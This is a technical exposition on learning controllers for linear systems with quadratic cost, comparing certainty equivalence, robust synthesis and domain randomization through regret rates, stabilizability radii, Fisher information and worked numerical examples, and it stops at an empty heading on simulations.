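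When Mania and colleagues submitted the paper to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer considered a system with four inputs and modest values for the other quantities. For that system, the theorem required a model error of 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. If errors shrink as 1/√N, reaching that level takes some 70 trillion times as much data as reaching an error of 1. The reviewer wrote that such accuracy is almost never available in practice and that the constants were too large for the result to count as an improvement on the robust bound. The authors conceded that their bounds were too conservative for numerical use, but defended the theorem as an explanation of why certainty equivalence had done badly with large errors and better than robust synthesis with small ones in the earlier simulations.

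The reviewer was right that no engineer could use the theorem to certify a controller, but its constants come from the proof technique and have little to do with how the controller behaves. In the table above, the excess cost is close to quadratic in the model error at errors of 0.01, twenty times the largest error the theorem covers. The faster rate is therefore relevant at errors much larger than those for which anyone can prove that it holds for a given system.

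### Learning while the system runs

So far, the engineer has collected data and then designed a fixed controller. An adaptive controller keeps updating its model while it operates. The usual measure of its performance is regret, the total cost over T steps minus T times the lowest achievable average cost. How much the controller should experiment depends on whether the excess cost grows linearly or quadratically with the model error.

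Some experimentation is necessary because data collected under a fixed gain k determine only the sum a + bk, not a and b separately. A common remedy is to add random exploration noise of variance s² to the input. By the completed square above, this adds (R + b²P)s² to the cost of each step. In the running example, a variance of 0.01 adds 11 to a cost of 112, an increase of about 10%.

More noise makes the estimate better. After T steps, the model error is of order 1/(s√T). If the excess cost is linear in that error, the regret is of order

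T × 1/(s√T) + T s² = √T/s + T s².

The first term falls with s and the second rises. They balance when s³ is about 1/√T, which means a variance of T^(−1/3) and a regret of order T^(2/3). If the excess cost is quadratic in the error, the regret is instead of order

T × 1/(s²T) + T s² = 1/s² + T s².

Because the controller tolerates small model errors better, it can explore less. The balance is now at an exploration variance of order T^(−1/2), which gives regret of order T^(1/2). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the variance is 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the regret is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

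Dean and colleagues had obtained the T^(2/3) rate in 2018 with their robust controller. Their algorithm was the first to run in polynomial time and guarantee, with high probability, that regret grows more slowly than T. An earlier method by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári achieved √T, up to logarithmic factors, by acting as if the most favorable plausible model were true, but nobody knew how to compute its controller efficiently. Certainty equivalence with shrinking noise reached the same rate by solving ordinary Riccati equations. Mania and colleagues stated their version of this result only informally, and they credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with observing it first.

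According to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, existing methods of this kind require either an initial stabilizing controller or extremely small initial parameter errors. The paper's method avoids this requirement by using direct adaptive control, which adjusts the controller itself instead of deriving it from an estimated model.

### Why the square root is usually the limit

Since the cost is quadratic, some researchers had hoped for regret that grows only logarithmically, as it does in many simpler learning problems with such costs. Simchowitz and Foster proved that this is impossible in general. Their argument uses systems that look identical under optimal control. If K⋆ is optimal for A and B, then the system with matrices A − ΔK⋆ and B + Δ has the same closed loop under K⋆ for any matrix Δ:

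(A − ΔK⋆) + (B + Δ)K⋆ = A + BK⋆.

In the running example with Δ = 0.1, the alternative system has a ≈ 1.061 and b = 1.1. Under the gain −0.106, both systems retain 94.4% of a deviation at each step, so a controller that always uses this gain cannot distinguish them. But the best gain for the alternative system is −0.115, and using −0.106 there adds 0.8 to the cost per step.

To distinguish such systems, the controller must deviate from K⋆x. Let D be the sum of the squared deviations over T steps. The deviations add a cost of order D, and the squared error in the estimate of Δ is of order 1/D at best. Over T steps, that error adds a cost of order T/D. The total, D + T/D, is smallest when D is √T, when it is also of order √T. The trade-off is the same as with random noise, however the controller chooses its deviations.

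For n state variables and p inputs, Simchowitz and Foster show that the best possible regret is of order √(p²nT), up to logarithmic factors, and that certainty equivalence with random exploration achieves it. The earlier guarantee was of order √((n + p)³T) and required a controllable system. With 100 state variables and two inputs, the new expression is about 50 times smaller. The lower bound holds even if the controller starts with a good model, because it concerns alternative systems whose distance from the original shrinks as T^(−1/4).

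Part of the improvement comes from a closer analysis of which errors exploration must reduce. The system's own noise is enough to estimate the closed loop A + BK without deliberate exploration, and errors in these n² directions add only a logarithmic term to the regret. Exploration noise is needed only for the remaining np directions, along which the closed loop does not change.

### When ordinary operation reveals enough

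The argument for the square root fails if what is already known is enough to tell the confusable systems apart. If b is known, the sum a + bk determines a, and if a is known, it determines b as long as k is not zero. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) proves an expected regret of order log² T in both cases. For a known A, it requires the optimal gain to have full rank, which is the matrix version of k not being zero. It also proves that without this condition regret can still grow as √T, even when B is the only unknown. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) recovers logarithmic regret in these settings by subtracting the known part of the dynamics before fitting the rest.

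The running example is one of the easy cases because only a is unknown. After t steps of near-optimal operation, the squared error in a is about 1/(9.17 t), so the excess cost per step is about 3,400/t. Each doubling of the running time T adds about 2,400 to the regret, which equals the cost of about 21 steps of optimal operation. If b were also unknown, the regret would grow as √T.

In September 2026, *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gave a more general condition. Liu calls a change to the model invisible if it leaves the closed loop under optimal feedback unchanged. Controller identifiability holds if no invisible change alters the optimal gain, at least to first order. Finding the optimal gain then does not require the full model, because whatever the data fail to reveal does not affect the gain to first order.

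Liu illustrates this with two state variables and one input. The input acts on the first variable, and the optimal feedback is u = −0.3 x₁. If the input and x₁ also affect the second variable, by the amount s(0.3 x₁ + u), this amount is always zero under optimal feedback, so s cannot be estimated from the data. This is harmless because the optimal gain does not depend on s. If the same amount enters the equation for x₁, s still cannot be estimated, but not knowing it is harmful because the optimal gain now depends on it.

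Liu proves that, for models within a distance of order T^(−1/4) from a known one, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as log T if controller identifiability holds and as √T if it fails. This regret stays bounded in the special case where the optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction. With a positive penalty on every input, however, controller identifiability is a demanding condition. If A is also invertible, it holds only when ordinary operation identifies the whole model.

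Building on Liu's work, Vignola and colleagues showed that the condition is easier to meet when some inputs carry no penalty. With one state variable and R = 0, the optimal gain is −a/b, which cancels the whole deviation at every step. The invisible changes multiply a and b by the same factor, so they don't change the gain. With R > 0 and both coefficients unknown, the condition fails.

Their algorithm starts from a controller known to stabilize the system and explores with random noise for a period of order log T. It then applies certainty equivalence without added noise, returning permanently to the initial controller if the state or the new gain becomes too large. Wherever controller identifiability holds, the expected regret is of order log² T. Unlike Liu's result, this does not require a known model near the true one. But the constant in the regret depends on the system and can become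 arbitrarily large near systems where identifiability fails.

Removing the input penalty does not by itself prevent √T regret. Vignola and colleagues give a family of systems in which worst-case regret grows at that rate even with R = 0. The constant in their lower bound is small, and the bound exceeds zero only after about 44 million steps. It therefore establishes the growth rate but not how much such a system would lose over a realistic running time.

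For a controller with no input penalty, it is enough to know in which directions the inputs push the state, without knowing how strongly. Vignola and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A force on the cart changes the cart's speed and the pole's angular speed in a ratio that depends only on the pole's length, which is easy to measure. One version of the algorithm used this ratio and estimated only the overall strength of the input, while another estimated the two effects separately. Over 700,000 steps and 100 repetitions, the first version's regret was consistent with the polylogarithmic bound, while the second's grew visibly faster.

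## When the estimate is too coarse to stabilize the system

In the running example, the cost rises only slightly when the estimate of a is slightly off, but larger errors can make it infinite. The table shows the results of using certainty equivalence with a coarse estimate. The true a is still 1.05 and the lowest achievable cost is 112.4.

| Estimate of a | Gain | Share of a deviation left after one step | Excess cost |
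|---|---|---|---|
| 1.010 | −0.0425 | 1.0075 | infinite |
| 1.016 | −0.0505 | 0.9995 | 3,137 |
| 1.020 | −0.0564 | 0.994 | 217 |
| 1.080 | −0.159 | 0.891 | 15 |
| 1.100 | −0.195 | 0.855 | 33 |
| 1.250 | −0.451 | 0.599 | 207 |
| 1.800 | −1.245 | −0.195 | 1,499 |

An estimate of 1.02 nearly triples the cost. If the estimate is below about 1.0156, the gain is too weak to stabilize the system. At 1.01, the controller slows the growth of a deviation from 5% a step to 0.75% but does not stop it. Overestimates raise the cost far less. An estimate of about 1.26 raises it as much as an estimate of 1.02 does, and an overestimate leaves the system unstable only if it exceeds about 2.45.

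To see why, let L̂ be the share of a deviation that the controller would leave in place if the estimate â were correct. On the true system it leaves L̂ + (a − â), which must lie between −1 and 1. An underestimate must be smaller than 1 − L̂, while an overestimate can be as large as 1 + L̂. The heavy penalty on input makes L̂ about 0.96 for an estimate of 1.02, so the margin is 0.04 for an underestimate and 1.96 for an overestimate. Overestimating a leads to stronger feedback than necessary, which wastes input but moves the closed loop away from the nearer boundary. For b, the safe error is an underestimate, which also leads to stronger feedback.

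If the weight on the input were 1 instead of 1,000, any estimate of a between about 0.1 and 2.4 would give a stabilizing gain.

With the original weights, certainty equivalence fails in just under one in five cases after 25 of the ten-step experiments, about one in 28 after 100, and fewer than one in 5,000 after 400. The failure rate falls so quickly because the spread of the estimates shrinks while the threshold stays fixed. But the rate never reaches zero, so the average cost over all possible datasets is infinite however many experiments the engineer runs. Theorems about designing a controller once from a fixed dataset therefore usually bound the cost with a stated probability.

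### The price of caution

Suppose 40 experiments give an estimate of 1.01 for a, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.07. The certainty-equivalent controller does not stabilize the true system. The standard robust design uses −0.142, the optimal gain for the upper end of the interval, a = 1.07. Its cost on the true system is 120, only 8 above the optimum.

Robust synthesis raises the control cost more when there is less data. After five experiments, the interval extends about 0.22 to either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the robust design then has a cost of about 346, three times the optimum. Certainty equivalence would achieve the optimum of 112.4 in that case, but with estimates from five experiments it fails to stabilize the system about one time in three.

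Fujinami and colleagues consider a much wider interval, from 0.3 to 1.8. The optimal gain for a = 1.8 is −1.245, and it stabilizes every system in the interval. On the true system, its cost is about 1,610, or 14 times the optimum. This exceeds the cost of 1,103.5 for cancelling the whole deviation at every step, because the gain overshoots and turns a deviation of 1 into −0.19.

For an interval this wide, designing for the most unstable model is no longer the best robust choice. If a were 0.3, the gain of −1.245 would overshoot so far that its cost would exceed 14,000. Minimizing the worst cost over the interval gives a gain of −1.05, and minimizing the worst excess cost gives about −0.925. The costs of these two gains on the true system are 1,103.5 and about 870.

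### Robust stabilizability

A theorem about a robust design must establish how small the confidence set has to be for one controller to stabilize every model in it. For this purpose, Fujinami and colleagues call a set of models M-robustly stabilizable by certainty equivalence if it contains a model whose optimal controller keeps the size of the long-run state covariance at or below M for every model in the set. They call a system (M, r)-robustly stabilizable if every set of models within distance r of it has this property.

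The running example has this property with M = 20 and r = 0.75. For any set of values between 0.3 and 1.8, the optimal gain for the largest value reduces a deviation to less than 97% of its size in one step, in every model in the set. The variance of the state therefore stays below 20.

This property can shorten the burn-in, the amount of data needed before a performance guarantee starts to hold. Once the confidence set lies within distance r of the true system, some controller has a bounded cost on every model in the set. The robust design minimizes the worst excess cost, so it cannot choose a controller that fails on any of them. If the true system is in the set, the chosen controller stabilizes it. The width of the confidence set shrinks as 1/√N, which leads to the condition

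N ≥ c (d + log(2/δ)) / (r² λ),

where d is the number of unknown parameters, δ is the allowed probability of failure, c is a universal constant, and λ measures how much one experiment reveals in the least informative direction. Doubling r cuts this requirement to a quarter.

If the estimate is as poor as 1.01, certainty equivalence fails, but the robust design succeeds with any confidence set that contains 1.05 and lies between 0.3 and 1.8.

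The definition requires a common stabilizing controller that is also optimal for some model in the set. Fujinami and colleagues leave a weaker condition to future work. In their simulations of the three-state system from Dean and colleagues, using 500 random seeds, robust synthesis and domain randomization both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did.

### The guaranteed radius and the real one

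Every stabilizable system is robustly stabilizable for some r, though the r that general theory guarantees can be tiny. From the perturbation bounds of Simchowitz and Foster, Fujinami and colleagues derive the radius

r = 1 / (256 ‖P‖⁵), with M = 2‖P‖.

In the running example, ‖P‖ is 112.4 and the guaranteed radius r is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Certainty equivalence actually stabilizes the system until a is underestimated by 0.034, about 160 billion times r. Reducing the typical error in a to r would take nearly 10²⁴ experiments.

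The fifth power comes from multiplying three worst-case bounds. A model error of ε changes the effect of the feedback by at most 32‖P‖^(7/2) ε. The closed-loop matrix has a norm of at most ‖P‖^(1/2), and the state covariance under optimal control has a norm of at most ‖P‖. The exponents add up to 5. With an error no larger than r, the proof shows that the covariance Σ under the certainty-equivalent controller satisfies

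‖Σ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ + ½‖Σ‖,

so ‖Σ‖ is at most 2‖P‖ and the system is stable.

Each bound has to cover every system with the same ‖P‖, and most systems are far from the worst case in all three respects. In the running example, the first bound allows the gain to change by 480 million times the error in a, but the actual factor for small errors is 1.75.

Such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Fujinami and colleagues stress about their own burn-in times. Their robust guarantee also requires an amount of data that grows as ‖P‖⁴, and ‖P‖⁴ is about 160 million here.

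### Systems that are hard to stabilize by either method

A few dozen experiments are enough to stabilize the running example with a robust design. For some systems, no method can manage with a reasonable amount of data. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, give a simple case with two state variables:

x₁' = x₁ + α x₂ + w₁,  x₂' = u + w₂.

The input can influence x₁ only through x₂, so the engineer needs to know the sign of α to push x₁ in the right direction. With the feedback u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, stability requires αk₁ to be negative, and no fixed gain achieves this for both α and −α. While the data are consistent with both signs, the robust problem is infeasible, so the engineer at least knows there is a problem. Certainty equivalence instead uses the estimated sign, which may be wrong. The number of samples needed to learn the sign grows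 without bound as α approaches zero.

Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to find a stabilizing gain can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, regardless of the algorithm. This can happen in underactuated systems, which have fewer inputs than state variables. If the couplings between the variables are not too weak, the growth is at most exponential in the controllability index, the number of steps it takes for the inputs to influence every part of the state.

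In their hard examples, the noise does not reach every state variable, which makes the system difficult to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents systems that are easy to identify but still hard to stabilize. In these systems, the input enters at the end of a chain of n variables and passes from one to the next with strength v until it reaches x₁, which grows by a factor r > 1 at each time step. The input may also act on x₁ directly, with a small strength b₁.

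Because the input takes n steps to travel down the chain, the controller has to counter a deviation that keeps growing in the meantime. The entries of the stabilizing gains therefore grow exponentially with n. Multiplied by such large gains, even a tiny direct effect b₁ can destabilize the system. Zeng and colleagues prove that one fixed gain can stabilize both the system with b₁ = 0 and the system with b₁ = m only if

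m < (2v / (r − 1))ⁿ.

They assume that v is less than (r − 1)/2, so the limit shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. Telling two such similar systems apart takes at least

N ≥ (σ_w² / 2σ_u²) × ((r − 1) / 2v)²ⁿ × log(1/(3δ))

samples, where σ_w² and σ_u² are the variances of the noise and the input. With r = 2 and v = 0.25, each additional variable quadruples this number, and ten additional variables multiply it by about a million.

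Zeng and colleagues tested both design methods. For certainty equivalence, they assumed that the engineer knows everything except b₁, a single coefficient that is trivial to estimate. They ran 200 simulations for each n and recorded how much data it took for at least 90% of the controllers to stabilize the system. The amount grew exponentially with n. For robust control, they searched for one gain that stabilizes both systems, using a convex test that requires the same proof of stability to work for both. The largest difference m for which the search succeeded fell exponentially with n. Since this largest m measures how much error the design tolerates, and estimation errors shrink only as 1/√N, the data requirement again grows exponentially.

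*Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) shows that controllers that also use past states can stabilize pairs of systems that no fixed gain can. For two unstable one-variable systems with the same b, a common fixed gain exists only if their values of a differ by less than 2, because both closed-loop coefficients must lie between −1 and 1. If the controller also uses the previous state, the limit rises to 4. With enough memory, one linear controller can stabilize both systems in the 2023 pair.

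But memory does not help when the sign of the input's effect is unknown. The follow-up paper proves that no linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilize both of two unstable one-variable systems that differ only in the sign of b. The same is true of a hard pair from Tsiamis and colleagues. In simulations, a short memory did not remove the exponential growth either. When the controller used the current state and the two before it, the tolerable difference in b₁ still fell exponentially as n rose from 2 to 5. Convex tests of the kind used in 2023 cannot exploit memory, so the follow-up paper uses random perturbation to search for controllers.

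### Learning without a stabilizing controller

In the experiments so far, the engineer could stop after a few steps and start again from zero, but a controller that learns during continuous operation cannot. If the running example goes 100 steps without control, the typical deviation reaches about 410, and the expected cost of a single step is about 169,000.

Many learning algorithms therefore assume that the engineer already has some stabilizing controller, which may be far from optimal. This controller keeps the state bounded while the algorithm collects data, as *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) explains. Policy gradient methods, which improve a controller in small steps that lower its cost, also need to start from a stabilizing controller because the long-run cost of an unstable one is infinite and has no gradient.

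The algorithm of Simchowitz and Foster starts with such a controller and adds random noise to its inputs. It re-estimates the model at intervals that double, and switches to certainty equivalence only when its error bound is below 1/(162‖P‖⁵), with P computed from the estimated model. In the running example, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The algorithm would keep using the initial controller for more than 10²³ steps, although certainty equivalence would almost certainly be safe after a few thousand. A practical version would need a much looser test.

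According to Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025) in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, finding the first stabilizing controller may be as hard as finding the optimal one. Identifying a system with n state variables from a single run takes at least n steps. The state can grow exponentially during those steps, a result that *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) credits to Chen and Hazan.

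Hafshejani and Faradonbeh (2026), in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization*, measured how often certainty equivalence fails when there is no initial controller. They simulated a chemical reactor with four state variables and two unstable modes (independent patterns of motion). Without control, its state grows to a size of about 10¹⁰ within ten seconds. They applied random inputs, estimated the model, and checked whether the resulting gain stabilized the true system. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of the number and length of the experiments.

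The failure rate fell exponentially with the total observation time, so a few long experiments worked about as well as many short ones. Stronger inputs helped much less. In the fitted formula, the logarithm of the failure rate is proportional to the observation time and to log(1 + σ_u²), where σ_u² is the input variance. Observing for ten times as long multiplies the logarithm of the failure rate by ten, while raising the input variance from 1 to 10 multiplies it by about 3.5. Hafshejani and Faradonbeh explain that strong inputs dominate the state, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

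Weakening the excitation of one stable mode made the estimated model much less accurate but barely changed the failure rate. An error in a part of the system that settles on its own does not necessarily affect stability, so the overall model error can be a poor predictor of whether the controller will work.

Toso and colleagues use this to get by with much less data when only a few of many modes are unstable. Their method first learns the directions in which the system is unstable, and then solves a series of easier control problems restricted to those directions. These problems discount future costs, which has the same effect as shrinking the growth of the state at every step. In the running example, even a gain of zero would stabilize the discounted system if the discount factor were below about 0.907.

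Robust synthesis can also supply the first controller. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (Treven, Curi and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that explores until it finds a controller that stabilizes every system in an ellipsoid of plausible models. With high probability it finds one quickly, and the engineer can then switch to an algorithm that requires a stabilizing controller, such as certainty equivalence with exploration noise. The search adds only a constant to the regret.

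## Which method uses plentiful data best

Dean and colleagues proved that the excess cost of their robust controller is at most of order 1/√N, while Mania and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/N for certainty equivalence. Both results are upper bounds, so the difference between them does not show that robust synthesis converges more slowly. In 2025, Fujinami and colleagues proved that a robust design also reaches 1/N. With plentiful data, the excess cost of that design is therefore at most a constant factor larger than that of certainty equivalence. That factor depends on how precisely the data determine each parameter and how much an error in that parameter raises the control cost.

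### What the data reveal and what errors cost

The Fisher information matrix, FI, measures how precisely one experiment determines the parameters. Let z be the state and input at one step, stacked into a single vector. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the information about each row of A and B is

(1/σ²) × the sum over all steps of E[z zᵀ].

After N experiments, the covariance of the least-squares estimation error is close to (N·FI)⁻¹. A coefficient is therefore easy to learn if the state or input it multiplies is large compared with the noise.

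In the running example, where only a is unknown, the last step of a ten-step experiment provides Fisher information of about 27, which gives the typical error of 1/√(27N) used so far. Using all ten steps raises the Fisher information to about 120 and halves the typical error.

The cost Hessian, H, measures how strongly each error raises the cost of the certainty-equivalent controller. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, define it as the matrix of second derivatives of the excess cost with respect to the estimated parameters, taken at the true parameters. Fujinami and colleagues give an explicit formula for LQR:

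H = Jᵀ (Σ ⊗ Ψ) J.

J contains the derivatives of the optimal gain with respect to the parameters, Σ is the state covariance under optimal control, and Ψ is R + BᵀPB. The Kronecker product Σ ⊗ Ψ is a matrix of weights for the entries of the gain. The formula comes from applying the earlier exact cost identity to a small error. If e is the vector of parameter errors, the excess cost is approximately eᵀHe. H is half the matrix of second derivatives, but the factor of two does not affect the comparisons below.

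When only a is unknown, as in the running example, H is the factor of about 31,000 that multiplied ε² earlier. If b is also unknown, the gain changes by −1.75 per unit of error in a but only by 0.09 per unit of error in b, so an error in a degrades performance about 375 times as much as an equal error in b. If the estimate of a is 0.001 too high and the estimate of b is 0.019 too high, their effects on the gain cancel to first order.

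When all entries of A and B are unknown, some combinations of parameter errors always leave the gain unchanged to first order. With n state variables and p inputs, the model has n(n + p) parameters but the gain has only np entries, so there are at least n² independent combinations of this kind.

### The best achievable excess cost

Averaging eᵀHe over the estimation errors gives the leading term for certainty equivalence, setting aside the rare datasets that yield an unstable controller:

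trace(H·FI⁻¹) / N.

In the running example, the excess cost after N experiments is about 1,140/N with only the last step of each experiment and 260/N with all ten steps. After 400 experiments, using all ten steps lowers the excess cost from about 3 to 0.65.

No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved a lower bound of this form for data from one long run. Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, proved one for repeated experiments. Fujinami and colleagues sharpened it into the following statement: for any way of turning data into a controller, some system very close to the true one has an expected excess cost of at least

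(1/8) × trace(H·FI⁻¹) / N.

The theorem has to cover neighboring systems because a method could ignore the data and always return the optimal gain for one particular system. Such a method would have no excess cost on that system but would do badly on its neighbors.

The worst case over all possible systems would also be uninformative. Lee and colleagues show that N times the worst excess cost is infinite, even for stable systems with one state variable. Their example has a = 1 − γ and b = γ, with equal weights on state and input. As γ approaches zero, the input loses its effect on a state that decays very slowly on its own, and the optimal gain becomes extremely sensitive to b. Each tenfold reduction in γ raises the lower bound about a hundredfold.

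The proof of the local bound has three steps.

1. Draw a system at random from the small neighborhood. The worst excess cost in the neighborhood is at least as large as the average over this draw.
2. Use the cost identity to write the excess cost as a weighted squared error in the gain.
3. Apply the Van Trees inequality, which limits how accurately any method can estimate a quantity that depends on randomly drawn parameters. The covariance of the gain error is at least about J (N·FI + I₀)⁻¹ Jᵀ, where I₀ is the information contained in the random draw itself. I₀ does not grow with N, so it becomes negligible, and weighting the rest by Σ and Ψ gives the trace.

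Lee and colleagues explain that learning is hardest when a change in the system is difficult to detect in the data but strongly affects the optimal gain. Their lower bound grows exponentially with the number of state variables for some families of systems, but only in proportion to np for families whose other properties do not depend on size.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also proved that certainty equivalence attains the optimal rate, up to a constant and a factor logarithmic in the number of state variables. Fujinami and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor. Their lower bound and the main result of Wagenmaker and colleagues both assume a system that is stable without control, which excludes the running example. Lee and colleagues allow unstable systems if the engineer has a controller that stabilizes them during the experiments. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) extends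 this kind of bound to systems with partial, noisy measurements.

### Choosing experiments for the task

Once certainty equivalence is close to the limit, a different design method can improve performance only slightly, but better experiments can still lower the limit. The Fisher information depends on the inputs, so an engineer can choose inputs that reduce the trace. The algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues alternates between estimating the model and choosing the inputs that would minimize the trace if the current estimate were correct.

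In one example, n identical state variables each have their own input, but the cost weights one variable much more heavily than the others. With suitable values for the weights and noise, inputs designed for this cost lead to an excess cost n times lower, up to constants, than inputs designed to identify the whole model as accurately as possible. Compared with the best choice of random noise, the excess is n² times lower, again up to constants.

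Wagenmaker and colleagues show that an adaptive controller that stays close to optimal feedback, with regret of order √T, yields poor data for designing a final controller. A controller designed from T steps of such data can have excess cost of order 1/√T, compared with order 1/T when the data come from dedicated experiments.

### Rates for the three designs

Fujinami and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with a robust design and with domain randomization. In the table, d is the number of unknown parameters, λ is the largest eigenvalue of H·FI⁻¹, and r is the robust stabilizability radius, within which one controller can stabilize every model. The table omits constants and the parts of the burn-in that all methods share.

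| Method | Leading term of the bound | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | trace(H·FI⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust synthesis | d λ / N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomization | trace(H·FI⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ |

The paper states the robust bound with a matrix norm that is at least λ, but the proof needs only λ. For domain randomization, the exponent of ‖B‖ is 12 in one place in the paper's text but 16 in the theorem and its proof.

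Suppose there are four unknown parameters and H·FI⁻¹ has the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1. The trace is 13, while d λ, the number of parameters times the largest eigenvalue, is 4 × 10 = 40. Ignoring constants, the robust design therefore needs about three times as much data as certainty equivalence for the same guarantee. The two would need the same amount if all the eigenvalues were equal, and the robust design would need four times as much if only one were nonzero.

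The constants widen the difference. In this case, at 95% confidence, the full theorems give upper bounds of about 350/N for certainty equivalence, 1,600/N for domain randomization and 4,900/N for the robust design, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/N.

When all entries of A and B are unknown, at most np of the n(n + p) eigenvalues are nonzero, so d λ is at least 1 + n/p times the trace. This minimum factor is 2 for the three-state system of Dean and colleagues. Computing both matrices for their six-step experiments gives a trace of about 5.0 and a d λ of about 19, which is 3.9 times the trace.

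The number of parameters, d, enters the robust bound through the size of the confidence set. If we rescale the parameters so that each error has variance 1/N, the squared length of the error vector is about d/N. An ellipsoid that contains the true system with high probability must therefore have a squared radius of order d/N in every direction. The robust bound allows for the entire error lying in the direction that degrades control performance most, which gives d λ / N.

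Domain randomization averages over the same ellipsoid. When models are spread uniformly over an ellipsoid in d dimensions, their variance in any one direction is 1/(d + 2) of the squared radius, which cancels the factor d and leaves the trace. The bound is smallest when only the estimate is sampled, which is certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues chose the whole ellipsoid because they wanted the widest distribution that preserves the optimal rate, and they hoped the spread would help when data are scarce.

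Like the guaranteed radius, the burn-in figures are far too pessimistic for estimating how much data each method needs. In the running example, ‖P‖¹⁰ is about 3 × 10²⁰ and ‖P‖¹¹ is about 4 × 10²². The ranking of the methods also partly reflects which proof was easier to tighten. Domain randomization has an even worse bound than certainty equivalence, although it stabilized the system earlier in simulations. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that the domain randomization controller does very badly near the true system while doing well on the other sampled models.

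### How far caution moves the gain

Fujinami and colleagues proved the 1/N rate only for their own robust design, which minimizes the worst excess cost. A Taylor expansion, which is not in their paper, suggests that the standard design, which minimizes the worst cost, has the same rate. Over a small set of models with radius ε, the worst cost of a gain K is approximately

C(K, θ̂) + ε g(K),

where g(K) measures how steeply the cost of K rises as the model moves away from the estimate. The first term is a bowl with its lowest point at the certainty-equivalent gain. The second term tilts the bowl slightly, which moves the lowest point by an amount of order ε. The certainty-equivalent gain is itself within order ε of the true optimum, so the robust gain is too. Its excess cost is therefore of order ε².

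The same reasoning applies to the convex program of Dean and colleagues. In the running example, it moves the gain by about 3.5ε when ε is small, so its excess cost also shrinks quadratically. The linear bound was loose because the proof bounded the actual cost by the worst-case cost. For any controller, the worst-case cost exceeds the optimum by order ε, even though the worst excess cost can be of order ε².

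*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) also gives a linear bound, for the case where the model is known but the noise distribution is not. Guarding against every distribution within a small distance of the observed one raises the cost by at most an amount proportional to that distance. This too is an upper bound, so the actual increase may shrink faster than the distance does.

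The next table shows how far three designs move the gain from its certainty-equivalent value in the running example, when the estimate is 1.05 and the set is centered on it.

| Half-width of the set | Lowest worst cost | Lowest worst excess cost | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.0355 | 0.0068 | 0.0074 |
| 0.010 | 0.0176 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |
| 0.005 | 0.0088 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

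Halving the set halves the shift for the standard design and cuts it to about a quarter for the other two. The standard design is always based on the upper end of the interval, while the other two account for models on both sides of the estimate, whose opposite effects on the gain cancel to first order.

The shift of the standard design therefore never becomes negligible compared with the estimation error, because both shrink as 1/√N. Let Z be the estimation error measured in standard errors, and suppose that the set extends c standard errors to either side. For small errors, the excess cost is proportional to

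(Z + c)² = Z² + c² + 2cZ.

Certainty equivalence has an excess cost of Z², which averages 1. The standard robust design's excess cost averages 1 + c². For an ordinary 95% interval, c is about 2, so with one unknown parameter this design needs about five times as much data as certainty equivalence to reach the same excess cost. The ellipsoid of Fujinami and colleagues is much wider. With one parameter and 95% confidence, its c is 8.7, so a design using it would need 76 times as much data.

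Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that for smooth optimization problems with independent data, replacing the unknown distribution or parameters with their estimates is at least as good, in large samples, as any robust or regularized version whose adjustment vanishes as data accumulate. The adjustment adds to the loss one term that is never negative and another that increases the spread without changing the average, so even someone who dislikes risk gains nothing from it. Lam restricts the claim to samples that are large relative to the number of decision variables and does not argue against robust methods elsewhere.

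The design that minimizes the worst excess cost shifts the gain away from the certainty-equivalent one, but with enough data this shift becomes much smaller than the estimation error. The design's excess cost should therefore approach that of certainty equivalence, including the constant. The argument extends to matrices because the ellipsoid is symmetric around the estimate, so shifting the gain reduces the excess cost for some models but raises it for their mirror images.

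The symmetry argument conflicts with a conjecture of Fujinami and colleagues. They did not prove a lower bound for robust synthesis, but they expect the factor between d λ and the trace to be fundamental, because a robust design selects the worst model in the set. No proof or refutation seems to have been published by December 2026. If the symmetry argument is right, the conjecture fails for the exact solution of the problem they analyze. A lasting gap exists for the more common design, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

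The advantage of symmetry may appear only with a lot of data, because the ellipsoid is so wide. In the running example, with the 95% set, the robust design shifts the gain by less than the typical estimation error only after about 20,000 of the ten-step experiments. With many parameters, domain randomization should need less data to reach that point. For 18 unknown parameters, the ellipsoid extends about 19 standard errors in each direction, but the sampled models have a standard deviation of only about 4 standard errors.

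### Simulations

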